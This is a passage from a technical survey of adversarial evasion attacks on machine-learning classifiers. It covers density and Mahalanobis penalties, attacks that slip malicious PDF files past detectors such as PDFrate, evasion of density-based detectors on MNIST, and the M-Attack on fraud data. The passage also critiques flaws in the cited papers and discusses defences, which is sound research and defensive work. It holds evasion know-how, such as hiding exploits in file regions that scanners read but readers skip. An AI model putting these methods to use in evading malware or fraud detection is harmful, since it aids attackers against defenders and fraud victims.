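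The gradient of the density term is scaled by $\lambda/(nh)$, so it shrinks with more samples $n$ or a wider bandwidth $h$. The same penalty weight $\lambda$ could therefore be far too weak in one application and overwhelming in another. Biggio and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that $\lambda/(nh)$ is comparable to the range of the classifier's score, or larger. Their malware experiments used at most the 50 nearest legitimate samples and a bandwidth of 10. This gives $nh = 500$, so they set $\lambda = 500$.

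They added the term to find inputs that the classifier would label legitimate. Descent on the score alone can lead into regions without real data and end at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. If the attacker uses a substitute classifier, it may also label points in those regions differently from the real one. The substitute is more reliable near legitimate samples, where the score also tends to be negative. The experiments had no separate density-based detector, so they measured how often attacks evaded the classifier but not how often they did so undetected.

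In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) warn that the kernel density term can also mislead the search, because some empty regions have negative scores and an attack drawn towards legitimate data may miss them. Missing them matters most when the perturbation budget is tight and the legitimate samples are too far to reach.

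### Handwritten digits and malicious PDF files

The first experiment, an illustration with handwritten digits, targeted a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The attack altered a 3 so that the classifier would label it a 7. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, and the whole attack could change it by up to 5,000.

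With $\lambda = 0$, the score fell quickly and the classifier soon gave the wrong label, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the score fell more slowly, and after 500 steps the image resembled a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The attack already worked without the density term, so adding the term did not help. It also made it doubtful that the result was an adversarial example, since a person might no longer call the image a 3.

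Malicious PDF files avoid this ambiguity, because a file with a working exploit is malicious however much harmless content it also contains. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and made five random splits into equal training and test sets. They represented each file by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. The classifier's threshold allowed a false positive rate of 0.5%.

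Without the density term, an attacker with full knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries, was somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust than either. Attackers who trained a substitute model on only 100 samples did almost as well as those with full knowledge.

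Setting $\lambda = 500$ made the attack on the linear SVM less successful, whatever the attacker knew. The attack on an RBF-kernel SVM became significantly more successful when the attacker had full knowledge, but the 2014 paper found no significant gain for attackers with a substitute. The attack's success increased most against neural networks, with both full and limited knowledge.

### Why the term helped some attacks and hurt others

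The difference comes from the slope of each classifier's score. A linear classifier computes $g(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, whose gradient is $w$ everywhere, so gradient descent never stalls. The most efficient attack keeps adding the keyword whose weight lowers the score most until its count reaches the cap of 100, then moves to the next. In most cases the first keyword was /Linearized. Any keyword added to resemble legitimate data lowers the score by less, so the density term wastes some of the changes the attacker is allowed.

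The score of an RBF-kernel SVM is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training samples,

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2\right) + b,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for malicious samples and $-1$ for legitimate ones, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. Far from every training sample, the bumps and their slopes vanish. With $\gamma = 1$, a sample at a squared distance of 10 contributes about 0.005% of its full height. Plain descent can come to rest in such a flat region while the score is still positive.

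Neural networks have the same problem for a different reason. The network in these experiments converted its internal score into an output $g$ between 0 and 1, so by the chain rule every component of the gradient of $g$ contains the factor $g(1-g)$. This factor is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only 0.001 when the output is 0.999. The gradient therefore shrinks as the output for a malicious file approaches 1, and for many malicious files, descent on $g$ alone could hardly start.

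The density estimate still slopes towards the legitimate samples in these places, and following that slope brings the attack to a region where the classifier's score falls again. The networks had seemed robust largely because the search had failed, since attacks on the same networks succeeded once the attacker had a direction to follow.

Even where imitation helped, it was incomplete because the attacker could not remove keywords that legitimate files rarely contain. Besides /Linearized, the attacks most often changed /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout, which occur mainly in legitimate files and are easy to add.

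### Aiming the term at a density-based detector

Carlini and Wagner used a density term to evade the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues, which is separate from the classifier and compares an input's last-layer activations with those of training samples from the predicted class. They first attacked only the classifier, to test whether the detector would flag the resulting examples.

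The kernel density detector worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher estimated density than the images they came from. Any threshold that accepts one of those original images also accepts its altered version, so an attacker hardly needs a density term. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detector cannot work on CIFAR-10.

That conclusion conflicts with the work of Feinman and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, who found low density to be a useful sign of attack on CIFAR-10. Differences in the attacks and networks may explain the disagreement. For instance, Carlini and Wagner searched for the nearest adversarial example in Euclidean distance, while Feinman and colleagues limited the number of changed pixels. The 80% figure therefore shows that low density is not a general property of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but not that every density estimate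 fails there.

MNIST required a detector-aware attack. Write $f(x)$ for the activations of the last hidden layer and $X_t$ for the training samples of class $t$, the label that the attacker wants. The detector's density score is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x') = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x')-f(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which the score would rise with distance from the data.) The attack minimises

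$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \eta,\; 0\big).$$

The terms $\|\delta\|_2^2$ and $\ell$ come from the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The new term $\ell_2$ is a hinge that penalizes an image only when its $-\log\mathrm{KDE}$ exceeds $\eta$, the median of that value over the training set. If the median is 5, an image with a value of 8 gets a penalty of 3, and one with a value of 5 or less gets none. Once an image's density is higher than that of half the training samples, raising it further doesn't reduce the penalty, so the attack can shrink the perturbation instead. The density term of Biggio and colleagues has no such limit and keeps rewarding closer resemblance to legitimate data.

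The logarithm makes the penalty easier to optimise. Carlini and Wagner stress that no single value of $c$ works if a term in the objective varies over several orders of magnitude, and raw density does exactly that. Taking the logarithm also changes the gradient. With respect to the activations, the slope of the penalty is

$$-\nabla_f \log \mathrm{KDE} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big(f(x') - \sum_{s} w_s f(s)\Big),$$

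where the weights $w_s$ sum to one and favour the nearest training samples. The pull is thus proportional to the distance from a local average of real data. The raw density used in the PDF attacks has the opposite behaviour at long range, where its pull fades to almost nothing.

The search first finds an ordinary adversarial example without accounting for the detector, which usually catches it. A second phase starts from that example and minimises the full objective until the detector accepts it. Using two phases allows a different constant $c$ in each, one for crossing the classifier's boundary and another for raising the density. To save computation, Carlini and Wagner estimated density from 100 randomly chosen training samples instead of the whole set.

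The attack succeeded on MNIST, but it raised the mean $L_2$ distortion from 2.05 on an undefended network to 3.81, an increase of 86%. People begin to notice the changes at that level. As in the test by Pang and colleagues, the median was a stricter target than a practical detector would set, so the increase may overstate the extra distortion needed to evade detection.

Hiding the detector's data from the attacker did not prevent the attack. In the limited-knowledge test, the defender built the density estimate from the first 95% of the training data, and the attacker built another from the remaining 5%. The attack still succeeded, with the same distortion. The attacker did not need the defender's data because both estimates describe the same distribution, and 100 samples had been enough for the earlier attack.

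Carlini and Wagner suggest that density is more useful on MNIST because the detector amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had found that similar methods resist attacks on MNIST. While testing another detector, based on principal components, they also found that the border pixels of clean MNIST samples are almost always zero, because the digits sit in the middle of the image. The last 74 of the 784 principal components, which mostly describe those pixels, account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance.

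Ordinary attacks give the border pixels small positive values, which a detector that examines the last principal components catches easily. An attacker can evade this detector by changing only the leading components. On CIFAR-10, the same test detected no difference between clean and adversarial images. Kamoi and Kobayashi later found a similar shift into low-variance directions in feature space.

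### When imitation has to preserve an exploit

Biggio and colleagues themselves raise an objection to imitation. An attacker can escape a classifier that draws its boundary around the malicious samples by moving away from them in almost any direction, including into empty space. If the boundary is instead drawn tightly around the legitimate samples, the attacker has to imitate them, which may be impossible because a malicious PDF file or network packet must still contain a working exploit, and the exploit may fix some of its features.

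Biggio et al. suggest training classifiers to enclose legitimate data, for example by penalising those that label low-density regions legitimate, or by adding attack samples to the training set. They expect this to raise the false positive rate, since a tight boundary also excludes unusual but legitimate files. Adding a density-based detector to an ordinary classifier has a similar effect. The attack on MNIST faced such a detector, but its images only had to keep looking like the same digit, whereas malware has to run.

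An attack with a fixed exploit can still imitate normal traffic if the detector measures only summary statistics. Fogla and colleagues could not freely change the exploit or encrypt the decoder for the rest of the attack code. They subtracted the byte counts of these two parts from the normal profile and re-encoded the remaining code to fit what was left. After padding, the whole packet had nearly normal byte frequencies.

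In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested imitation attacks against PDFrate, an online malware detector. PDFrate uses 202 features and reports the share of its 1,000 decision trees that classify a file as malicious. The attackers could change only 68 of the features, and could only increase 33 of those. Because decision trees have no useful gradient, the attackers trained an RBF-kernel SVM as a substitute and attacked it with the density-augmented objective. They then inserted dummy content into a part of each file that PDFrate scans but PDF readers skip, which left the exploit untouched.

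Before the attack, 97 of the 100 malicious files scored 100%. Afterwards, the median score was between 29% and 34%, depending on the data available to the attackers, and a separate analysis tool confirmed that the files were still malicious. Copying the feature values of legitimate files, without using a gradient, lowered the median to between 28% and 42%. Šrndić and Laskov did not run the gradient attack with $\lambda = 0$, so their results don't show how much of the drop came from the density term and how much from descent on the substitute's score.

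The density term also failed to restrict the search to possible files. For one file, the attack produced a size of −426,760 bytes, a PDF version of −4, and an author's name with a length of zero but 11 characters. The software rejected the impossible values and created the nearest file it could, which was good enough in this case. A penalty only discourages departures from real data, and a large enough gain in the classifier's score can outweigh it.

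Each file therefore needs to be checked to see whether the exploit survives. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes a copying attack that includes this check. For each malicious file, the attacker imitates the 30 files that the target classifier rates most benign, runs the 30 resulting files in an isolated environment, and keeps only those that still behave maliciously.

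Defenders can also force attackers to imitate more of the features of legitimate files. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) trained 100 SVMs, each on a small random subset of the features, and marked a file as uncertain when the vote was divided. A file that resembles legitimate ones in only some features fools only some of the SVMs. They tested this ensemble on the density-augmented attack files from the PDFrate study, which had easily fooled a single SVM.

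| Verdict on 100 files of each kind | Legitimate | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered legitimate files | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Unaltered malicious files | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| Attack files, made with substitute training data | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| Attack files, made with the original training data | 8 | 92 | 0 |

At most 8% of the attack files passed as legitimate, but 7% of the legitimate files were classified as uncertain and would need further examination. The attack had targeted a single SVM, so it did not account for this defence. Smutz and Stavrou argue that the random subsets leave no single predictable boundary to attack. An attacker who knew the ensemble could still run gradient descent on the sum of its members' scores, an attack they did not test.

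Tight enclosure also fails if the features do not capture the exploit. Smutz and Stavrou re-examined an attack by Maiorca and colleagues that hides malicious content inside a legitimate PDF file. Most of the measured features are therefore already normal. In one version, the attackers placed a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed section that PDFrate does not unpack. One of PDFrate's classifiers confidently labelled 93 of 100 such files legitimate, and another labelled 81. When Smutz and Stavrou submitted the embedded file on its own, the same two classifiers gave it malicious scores of 97.6% and 100%.

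## The Mahalanobis penalty for numerical and mixed-type data

A Mahalanobis penalty makes an attack on tabular data change correlated features together, as they change in real records. It needs only the covariance matrix of the data, whereas a kernel density term pulls an adversarial example towards individual clean samples, so the attacker has to store those samples and choose a bandwidth.

Suppose that two features each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. Then

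$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26&-4.74\\-4.74&5.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

The perturbations $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ each change both features by one standard deviation, and they have the same $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. But their squared Mahalanobis lengths, $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, are 1.05 and 20. Each is the squared Euclidean length, 2, divided by the variance of the clean data along that direction, which is 1.9 for $(1,1)$ and 0.1 for $(1,-1)$. Changing only the first feature, with $(1,0)$, gives a squared Mahalanobis length of 5.26, five times that of $(1,1)$.

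### Limiting the Mahalanobis length

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used this length as a perturbation budget to make classifiers more robust, not to evade detectors. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and argued that these examples should resemble what a real attacker could submit. In their credit data, for instance, loan size and duration have a correlation of 0.62, and perturbing all features equally would break that relationship.

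Their constraint multiplies the perturbation by a matrix $\Omega$ before measuring it:

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

If $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary budget. A diagonal $\Omega$ gives each feature its own limit, and Erdemir and colleagues tried several diagonal versions, including one that freezes the features an attacker cannot change. For the Mahalanobis version, they factor the inverse covariance as $\Sigma^{-1}=U^{\top}U$. Setting $\Omega=U$ and $p=2$ then limits the plain Mahalanobis length $\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. (The paper sets $\Omega=U^{\top}$, which gives the same length for a symmetric $U$ but not for every factorisation.)

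The attack takes gradient steps as PGD does. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget, the attack shrinks it:

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\|\Omega\delta\|_p}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ in the two-feature example, $(1,-1)$ shrinks to about $(0.22,-0.22)$, while $(1,1)$ shrinks only to about $(0.97,0.97)$.

This rescaling keeps the direction of the perturbation, so it does not generally return the nearest point within the budget. It turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.44,0)$, although the nearest permitted point is about $(0.66,0.27)$. The difference matters most for a linear classifier. If the loss has the constant gradient $g=(1,0)$, every step points the same way and the attack ends at $(0.44,0)$. The best perturbation within the budget is

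$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}}=(1,\,0.9),$$

which moves the first feature more than twice as far because it moves the second one with it. The rescaled attack obeys the constraint but does not find this direction. An attack that instead subtracts $\lambda\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ from the linear loss does find it, since its optimum is $\Sigma g/(2\lambda)$. A neural network's gradient changes from step to step, so the loss from rescaling may be smaller there.

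### The consistency theorem

Erdemir and colleagues support their constraint with a theorem that assumes Gaussian data. They call an adversarial example $\gamma$-consistent if its density is at least $\gamma$ under a Gaussian with mean zero and the covariance $\Sigma_y$ of class $y$. If the plain Mahalanobis length of the perturbation is at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives

$$0<\sqrt{2C-2\log\gamma}\;\le\;\varepsilon,\qquad C=-\log\!\big((2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma_y|^{1/2}\big),$$

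where $d$ is the number of features. Solving for $\gamma$ gives $\gamma\ge e^{C}e^{-\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $e^{C}$ is the density at the peak of the Gaussian, the density of the example should be lower than the peak by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon^2/2}$. That factor is 1.65 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 90 for $\varepsilon=3$.

The proof, however, evaluates the density at the perturbation $\delta$, not at the adversarial example $x+\delta$. The two densities agree only if the clean sample lies at the mean. For any other sample, the bound also has to include the sample's distance from the mean.

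### Training results

The experiments covered four kinds of data and used attacks from other researchers. For Windows malware, the attacks added bytes to the files without changing what the programs do. For PDF malware, they added, removed and swapped objects. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training under either a Euclidean or a Mahalanobis budget, using the best result among the reported budgets. The Mahalanobis budget uses the covariance of the class that the attacker imitates, such as benign files.

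| Attacked inputs still classified correctly (%) | Ordinary training | Euclidean budget | Mahalanobis budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| PDF malware | 11.1 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| Credit risk | 60.0 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Twitter spam | 17.5 | 89.6 | 92.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training of either kind. The credit test used 155 adversarial examples, so the 0.4-point gap there is less than one example. On Windows malware, training that perturbed only the features the attackers could change reached 95.8%, so knowing the attack helped much more than knowing the covariance.

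The Mahalanobis budget had a larger advantage against standard attacks on spam data. When training perturbations averaged 1 in Euclidean length under both budgets, the network trained with the Mahalanobis budget correctly classified 88.8% of the inputs generated by DeepFool, compared with 53.2% for the network trained with the Euclidean budget. None of these tests included a density-based detector, so they measure how much the constraint helps training, not whether it helps attacks evade detection.

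### Distance from the centre and from the original sample

A Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data, $\mu$. The constraint measures how far the attacker has moved it from the original sample. The triangle inequality connects the two plain distances:

$$D(x+\delta)\;\le\; D(x)+\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

If the detector rejects inputs beyond a plain distance $t$, the altered sample is certain to pass when the perturbation's Mahalanobis length is at most $t-D(x)$. The constraint therefore guarantees this only for samples that start far enough inside the threshold. The same inequality repairs the consistency theorem by showing that, for Gaussian data, the density of the adversarial example is at least $e^{C}e^{-(D(x)+\varepsilon)^2/2}$, which depends on the clean sample's distance $D(x)$.

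For two Gaussian features and a false positive rate of 5%, the squared threshold is $-2\ln 0.05=5.99$, so $t=2.45$. If a sample is at the mean, the detector accepts any perturbation with a Mahalanobis length of up to 2.45. It also accepts a clean sample at $(2.3,2.3)$, whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.36. Adding $(0.15,0.15)$ to this sample follows the correlation and has a Mahalanobis length of only 0.15, but it raises the distance to 2.51, so the detector rejects the perturbed sample.

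Such samples are fairly common. With two features, the share of clean data beyond a plain distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2}$, so 15% of samples lie beyond 1.95 and 5% beyond 2.45. A perturbation of length 0.5 could therefore push about 10% of clean samples over the threshold if it always pointed straight outwards.

Xu and colleagues' mixed-type attack also penalises distance from the original sample. They use the triangle inequality to argue that this keeps the altered sample near the data, but they apply it to squared distances, for which it does not hold. In the example, the squared distances of the clean sample and the perturbation are 5.57 and 0.02, which sum to 5.59. This is below the threshold of 5.99, but the altered sample's squared distance is 6.32, which is above it.

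The penalty also does not depend on where the original sample lies. In the earlier example of age and number of children, which also had a correlation of 0.9, raising the number of children by three standard deviations makes the young applicant's record suspicious. For an older applicant with few children, at $(1.5,-1.5)$, the same change makes the record ordinary, and its squared distance from the centre falls from 45 to 2.4. The penalty is 47 in both cases because the perturbation is $(0,3)$ in both.

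An attacker who expects a Mahalanobis detector can avoid this problem by penalising the distance that the detector measures. The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* penalises this distance in feature space.

Reports of Mahalanobis distances are easy to misread for the same reason. On the spam data, Erdemir and colleagues found that the squared length of the perturbation averaged 2.1 for ordinary attacks and 1.28 under their constraint, and they concluded that the constrained attacks were more realistic. The data have 31 features, so the squared distance of clean Gaussian samples from their mean averages 31, with a standard deviation of about 7.9. Both perturbations are small compared with that spread. The two averages also do not measure how far the spam was from the legitimate accounts before the attack.

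*TabAttackBench* defines its outlier rate with a similar mixture. It describes the rate as a measure of distance from the data distribution, but the printed formula measures distance from the original sample and compares it with a threshold meant for distance from the centre. Under that formula, an attack that leaves its input unchanged never produces an outlier, even if the clean sample was one. On the Adult census data set, the benchmark reports outlier rates at or near 100% for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and 14% to 34% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. If the code follows the formula, part of that gap may come from Carlini–Wagner attacks that failed and hardly changed the record.

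### Turning categories into probabilities

A covariance matrix can describe categories as well as numbers, but a gradient attack cannot move an applicant's family status partway from "child" to "parent". Xu and colleagues' attack, M-Attack, therefore searches over probabilities. For each categorical feature $i$, it keeps a list $\pi_i$ of each possible category's probability. The search starts with all the probability on the category in the original record.

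M-Attack draws categories from these lists, passes the resulting record to the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected loss. A random draw has no usable gradient, so the attack can use the Gumbel-softmax method, which replaces each draw with a nearly one-hot vector that varies smoothly with the probabilities. (A one-hot vector has a 1 for the chosen category and a 0 for every other.)

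The attacker also limits how many categories change. M-Attack approximates that number with the penalty

$$\Big[-\sum_i \log \pi_i(x_i)-\zeta\Big]^{+},$$

where $\pi_i(x_i)$ is the probability of keeping the original category and $\zeta$ is an allowance below which the penalty is zero. If a feature keeps its category with probability 0.9, its term is 0.11, close to the 0.1 changes expected. If it keeps its category with probability 0.01, the term is 4.6, although the feature can change only once. The penalty therefore makes near-certain changes much more expensive than a count would.

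Each iteration updates the numerical features and the probabilities together. The numerical features have an $L_1$ budget, which limits the sum of their absolute changes, so each gradient step changes only the feature with the steepest gradient. M-Attack then brings the numerical changes back within the budget and the probabilities back to valid values. After the last iteration, it draws records from the probabilities and keeps the one with the highest objective value.

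### A covariance matrix with categories in it

To measure distance, Xu and colleagues give every category its own column, which contains a 1 for records in that category and a 0 for the rest. They subtract each column's mean from the table to obtain $\tilde X$, and compute the ordinary covariance matrix from $N$ clean records:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N-1}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X .$$

Take a numerical feature and the column for one category. Let $N_1$ records belong to the category and $N_0$ not, and let the feature's averages in these groups be $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$. The overall average is $(N_0\bar x_0+N_1\bar x_1)/N$, so

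$$\operatorname{cov}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(N_1\bar x_1-N_1\frac{N_0\bar x_0+N_1\bar x_1}{N}\right)=\frac{N_0N_1}{N(N-1)}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_0).$$

For two category columns, let $N_{11}$ records have a 1 in both, $N_{10}$ only in the first, $N_{01}$ only in the second, and $N_{00}$ in neither. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(N_{11}-\frac{(N_{11}+N_{10})(N_{11}+N_{01})}{N}\right)=\frac{N_{11}N_{00}-N_{10}N_{01}}{N(N-1)}.$$

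The paper prints both formulas with the sign reversed. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are parents with an average age of 45, and the other 60 average 30. The covariance between age and the parent column is then $+3.6$, because parents are older, but the printed formula gives $-3.6$. A penalty built from the printed signs would be small for a change that lowers an applicant's age and makes them a parent. The matrix formula is correct, so code that computes the covariance from it would not have this problem.

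The penalised attack is

$$\max\; L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,(x'-x)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x'-x),$$

subject to the limits on the numerical changes and the number of changed categories. The penalty is the squared Mahalanobis length of the perturbation, and Xu and colleagues call it the Mix-Mahalanobis distance.

The limits favour changing few features, but the penalty is high when one correlated feature changes without the others. In the two-feature example, changing one feature by 1 gives a penalty of 5.26, while changing both by 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.26 for the same total $L_1$ change. The attacker therefore has to balance altering few features against keeping the alterations natural.

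### What truncation removes

The inverse $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ does not exist for one-hot data. The columns for the categories of one feature always add up to 1, so clean data have no variance in the direction that raises all of those columns equally, and the corresponding eigenvalue is zero. Xu and colleagues therefore keep only the $m$ largest eigenvalues $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and their eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$. With eigenvectors of unit length, the penalty becomes

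$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(v_i^{\top}\delta)^2}{s_i}.$$

Dropping the zero eigenvalues is harmless. Switching from one category to another lowers one column by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sum stays the same and the record never moves in the zero-eigenvalue direction. Dropping small nonzero eigenvalues is a problem because the penalty then leaves out movement in directions along which clean data hardly vary.

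The two-feature example has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. With $m=1$, the penalty keeps only the direction $(1,1)$. The penalty for the perturbation $(1,1)$ is still 1.05, but the penalty for $(1,-1)$ falls from 20 to 0. Even $(10,-10)$ has a penalty of 0, although its squared Mahalanobis length is 2,000. Because the penalty now penalizes the natural change but not the unnatural one, it steers the attack towards records that a full Mahalanobis detector would reject.

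Rare categories are especially likely to lose their penalty when small eigenvalues are dropped. Suppose a feature has two categories and is unrelated to all other features, and let $q$ be the share of records in the rarer category. The full penalty, which leaves out only the zero eigenvalue, is $1/(q(1-q))$ for switching category. This is 4 when the two categories are equally common and 101 when the rarer one has 1% of the records. But the feature's nonzero eigenvalue is $2q(1-q)$, which is only about 0.02 when the rarer category has 1% of the records. If the numerical features are standardised to variance 1, this eigenvalue is likely to be among the first dropped, which reduces the penalty for switching to zero.

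The effect on M-Attack depends on $m$, which Xu and colleagues do not report. They could have avoided the problem by dropping only the zero eigenvalues, or by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results on images suggest that the choice matters, since their detector recognised unfamiliar inputs mostly by using the low-variance directions.

### How M-Attack performed

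Xu and colleagues tested M-Attack on three public data sets. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, some of them fraudulent, with 108 numerical and 32 categorical features. Home Credit contains loan applications, with 73 numerical and 28 categorical features. Criteo records whether people clicked on advertisements, with 13 numerical and 7 categorical features. The researchers removed categorical features with more than 50 categories and trained a neural network with two layers and 64 hidden units on each data set.

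The first test checked whether the penalty kept altered records near clean ones. A kernel density estimate fitted to the clean training data scored clean test records, records attacked without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), and records attacked with a strong penalty ($\lambda=6$). The results appear as histograms without summary statistics. Most clean records had high log-densities, and so did most records attacked with $\lambda=6$. Records attacked with $\lambda=0$ scored clearly lower on all three data sets.

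This shows that the penalty raises density, but not that the high-density records fooled the classifier. A strong enough penalty would leave every record unchanged, so the densities would match those of the clean data exactly. The histograms have no accompanying attack success rate for $\lambda=6$, so they do not show how much the penalty reduced the attacker's success. Other experiments measure this trade-off directly.

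The second test measured how often attacks succeeded without being caught by the detector described earlier, which rejects about 10% of clean samples. M-Attack had a higher undetected success rate than the other methods on IEEE-CIS and Criteo, while every method did well on Home Credit. The attacks usually needed to change only a few features.

The two rival methods changed the numerical features first and then the categorical ones. One tried every combination of new categories for the most influential features, which means 100,000 combinations for five features with ten categories each. The other chose the categories one feature at a time. It was faster than both the exhaustive search and M-Attack, but M-Attack's running time did not grow with the number of categories it could change.

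Xu and colleagues do not report which penalty weight they used in this test or whether the competing methods had the same penalty. M-Attack's advantage could therefore come from its search method, the penalty, or both.

The third test distinguished between these explanations by adding the penalty to all methods. For 100 randomly chosen records, the researchers varied $\lambda$ and plotted the classifier's average loss against the average squared Mahalanobis length. M-Attack caused the highest loss at equal lengths, and its lead was largest when the lengths were small.

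The two-feature example suggests why. Suppose that changing either feature by 1 raises the loss by 2, and that $\lambda=1$. Changing the first feature alone adds a penalty of 5.26, which exceeds the increase in loss, so a method that handles one feature at a time does not make that change. Changing both raises the loss by 4 and adds a penalty of 1.05, but only a method that updates both together finds this improvement. Average loss is still an imperfect measure of success, because a few badly misclassified records can raise it.

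The evidence comes from one type of small network. Xu and colleagues left tree-based models, which are common for numerical and mixed-type data, for future work. They also did not adjust the detector in response to the attack. A defender who knew about truncation could, for example, test for movement along low-variance directions.

Using kernel density as the detector may have made evasion easier. IEEE-CIS has 140 features before each category gets its own column. Two independent records with 140 uncorrelated, standardised features are typically about 17 apart, so the bumps must be wide for any neighbours to contribute to the estimate, and wide bumps blur the correlations. In the two-feature example, a bandwidth of $h=\sqrt2$ adds 1 to the variance in every direction, which raises the variance along $(1,-1)$ from 0.1 to 1.1. Moving from the mean by $(1,-1)$ lowers the true log-density by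 10 but the blurred estimate by only 0.9. The detector is therefore weakest in the directions that a truncated penalty omits.

The success rate may also include many attacks that a fraudster would have no reason to make. Only 3.5% of the transactions in IEEE-CIS are fraudulent. If the test records had the same proportions, most successful attacks would cause the classifier to label legitimate payments as fraud. Erdemir and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only malicious or high-risk inputs.

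### Rules for valid records

A covariance matrix describes only average, linear relationships, but many relationships in tables are exact. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 attacks from 53 papers and distinguished feasible records, which obey the rules of their domain, from plausible ones, which also look realistic to someone who knows the data. An 18-year-old parent is feasible but would stand out among loan applicants. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the review, 13 adapt methods designed for images, usually by adding projections or penalties that keep the record valid. One of the other six, by Ju and colleagues, controls skewness and kurtosis as well as covariance. Skewness describes the asymmetry of a distribution, and kurtosis describes the weight of its tails.

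CaFA, a 2024 attack, derives rules from the data. As *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes it, CaFA first perturbs a record with a version of PGD that treats each feature according to its type. A logic solver then checks the record against the rules and, if necessary, changes some features until the record satisfies them. Such rules can exclude an impossible record that a penalty would only discourage, but they do not distinguish common valid records from rare ones.

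*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether an attack follows the rules that link a record's fields. One of its data sets contains loans whose monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. At 1% interest a month, a loan of 10,000 costs 332 a month over 36 months and 222 over 60, so an attacker who changes the term must also change the instalment. An ordinary gradient attack left an average of 3.7 successful records after the invalid ones were discarded. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, 2,071 remained. Restricting it to fields a borrower could influence raised the number to 2,832, since all the altered records were now valid.

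Zeng and colleagues' results on IEEE-CIS are directly relevant to M-Attack, which could alter any feature in that data set. Making the categories valid during the attack raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7. Restricting the attacker to fields that a customer could plausibly control then reduced it to 4.3. Their attack and network were different, so the figures do not transfer to M-Attack, but they suggest that M-Attack's success rate overstates what a real fraudster could do.

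They also tried a simple defence that limits each numerical feature to within three standard deviations of its mean, but it gave no reliable benefit. A check on single features cannot detect $(1,-1)$ in the two-feature example, because each value is only one standard deviation from its mean and only the combination is unusual. The benchmark did not include a detector based on the joint density of the features.

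*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA as a test of robustness under realistic attacks, but AURORA does not account for correlations. It adds the Euclidean distance between numerical features to the number of category columns that differ, so it rates $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ as equally realistic. Its threshold is also lenient enough that an attacker could change every category in a record, leave the numbers alone, and still have the result count as fully realistic. Switching one category changes two columns, and the threshold allows two columns for every categorical feature, plus an amount based on the medians of the numerical features.

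He and colleagues replace the covariance matrix with a model that can learn more complicated relationships, and search for adversarial examples inside an autoencoder.

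## Searching for adversarial examples inside a generative model

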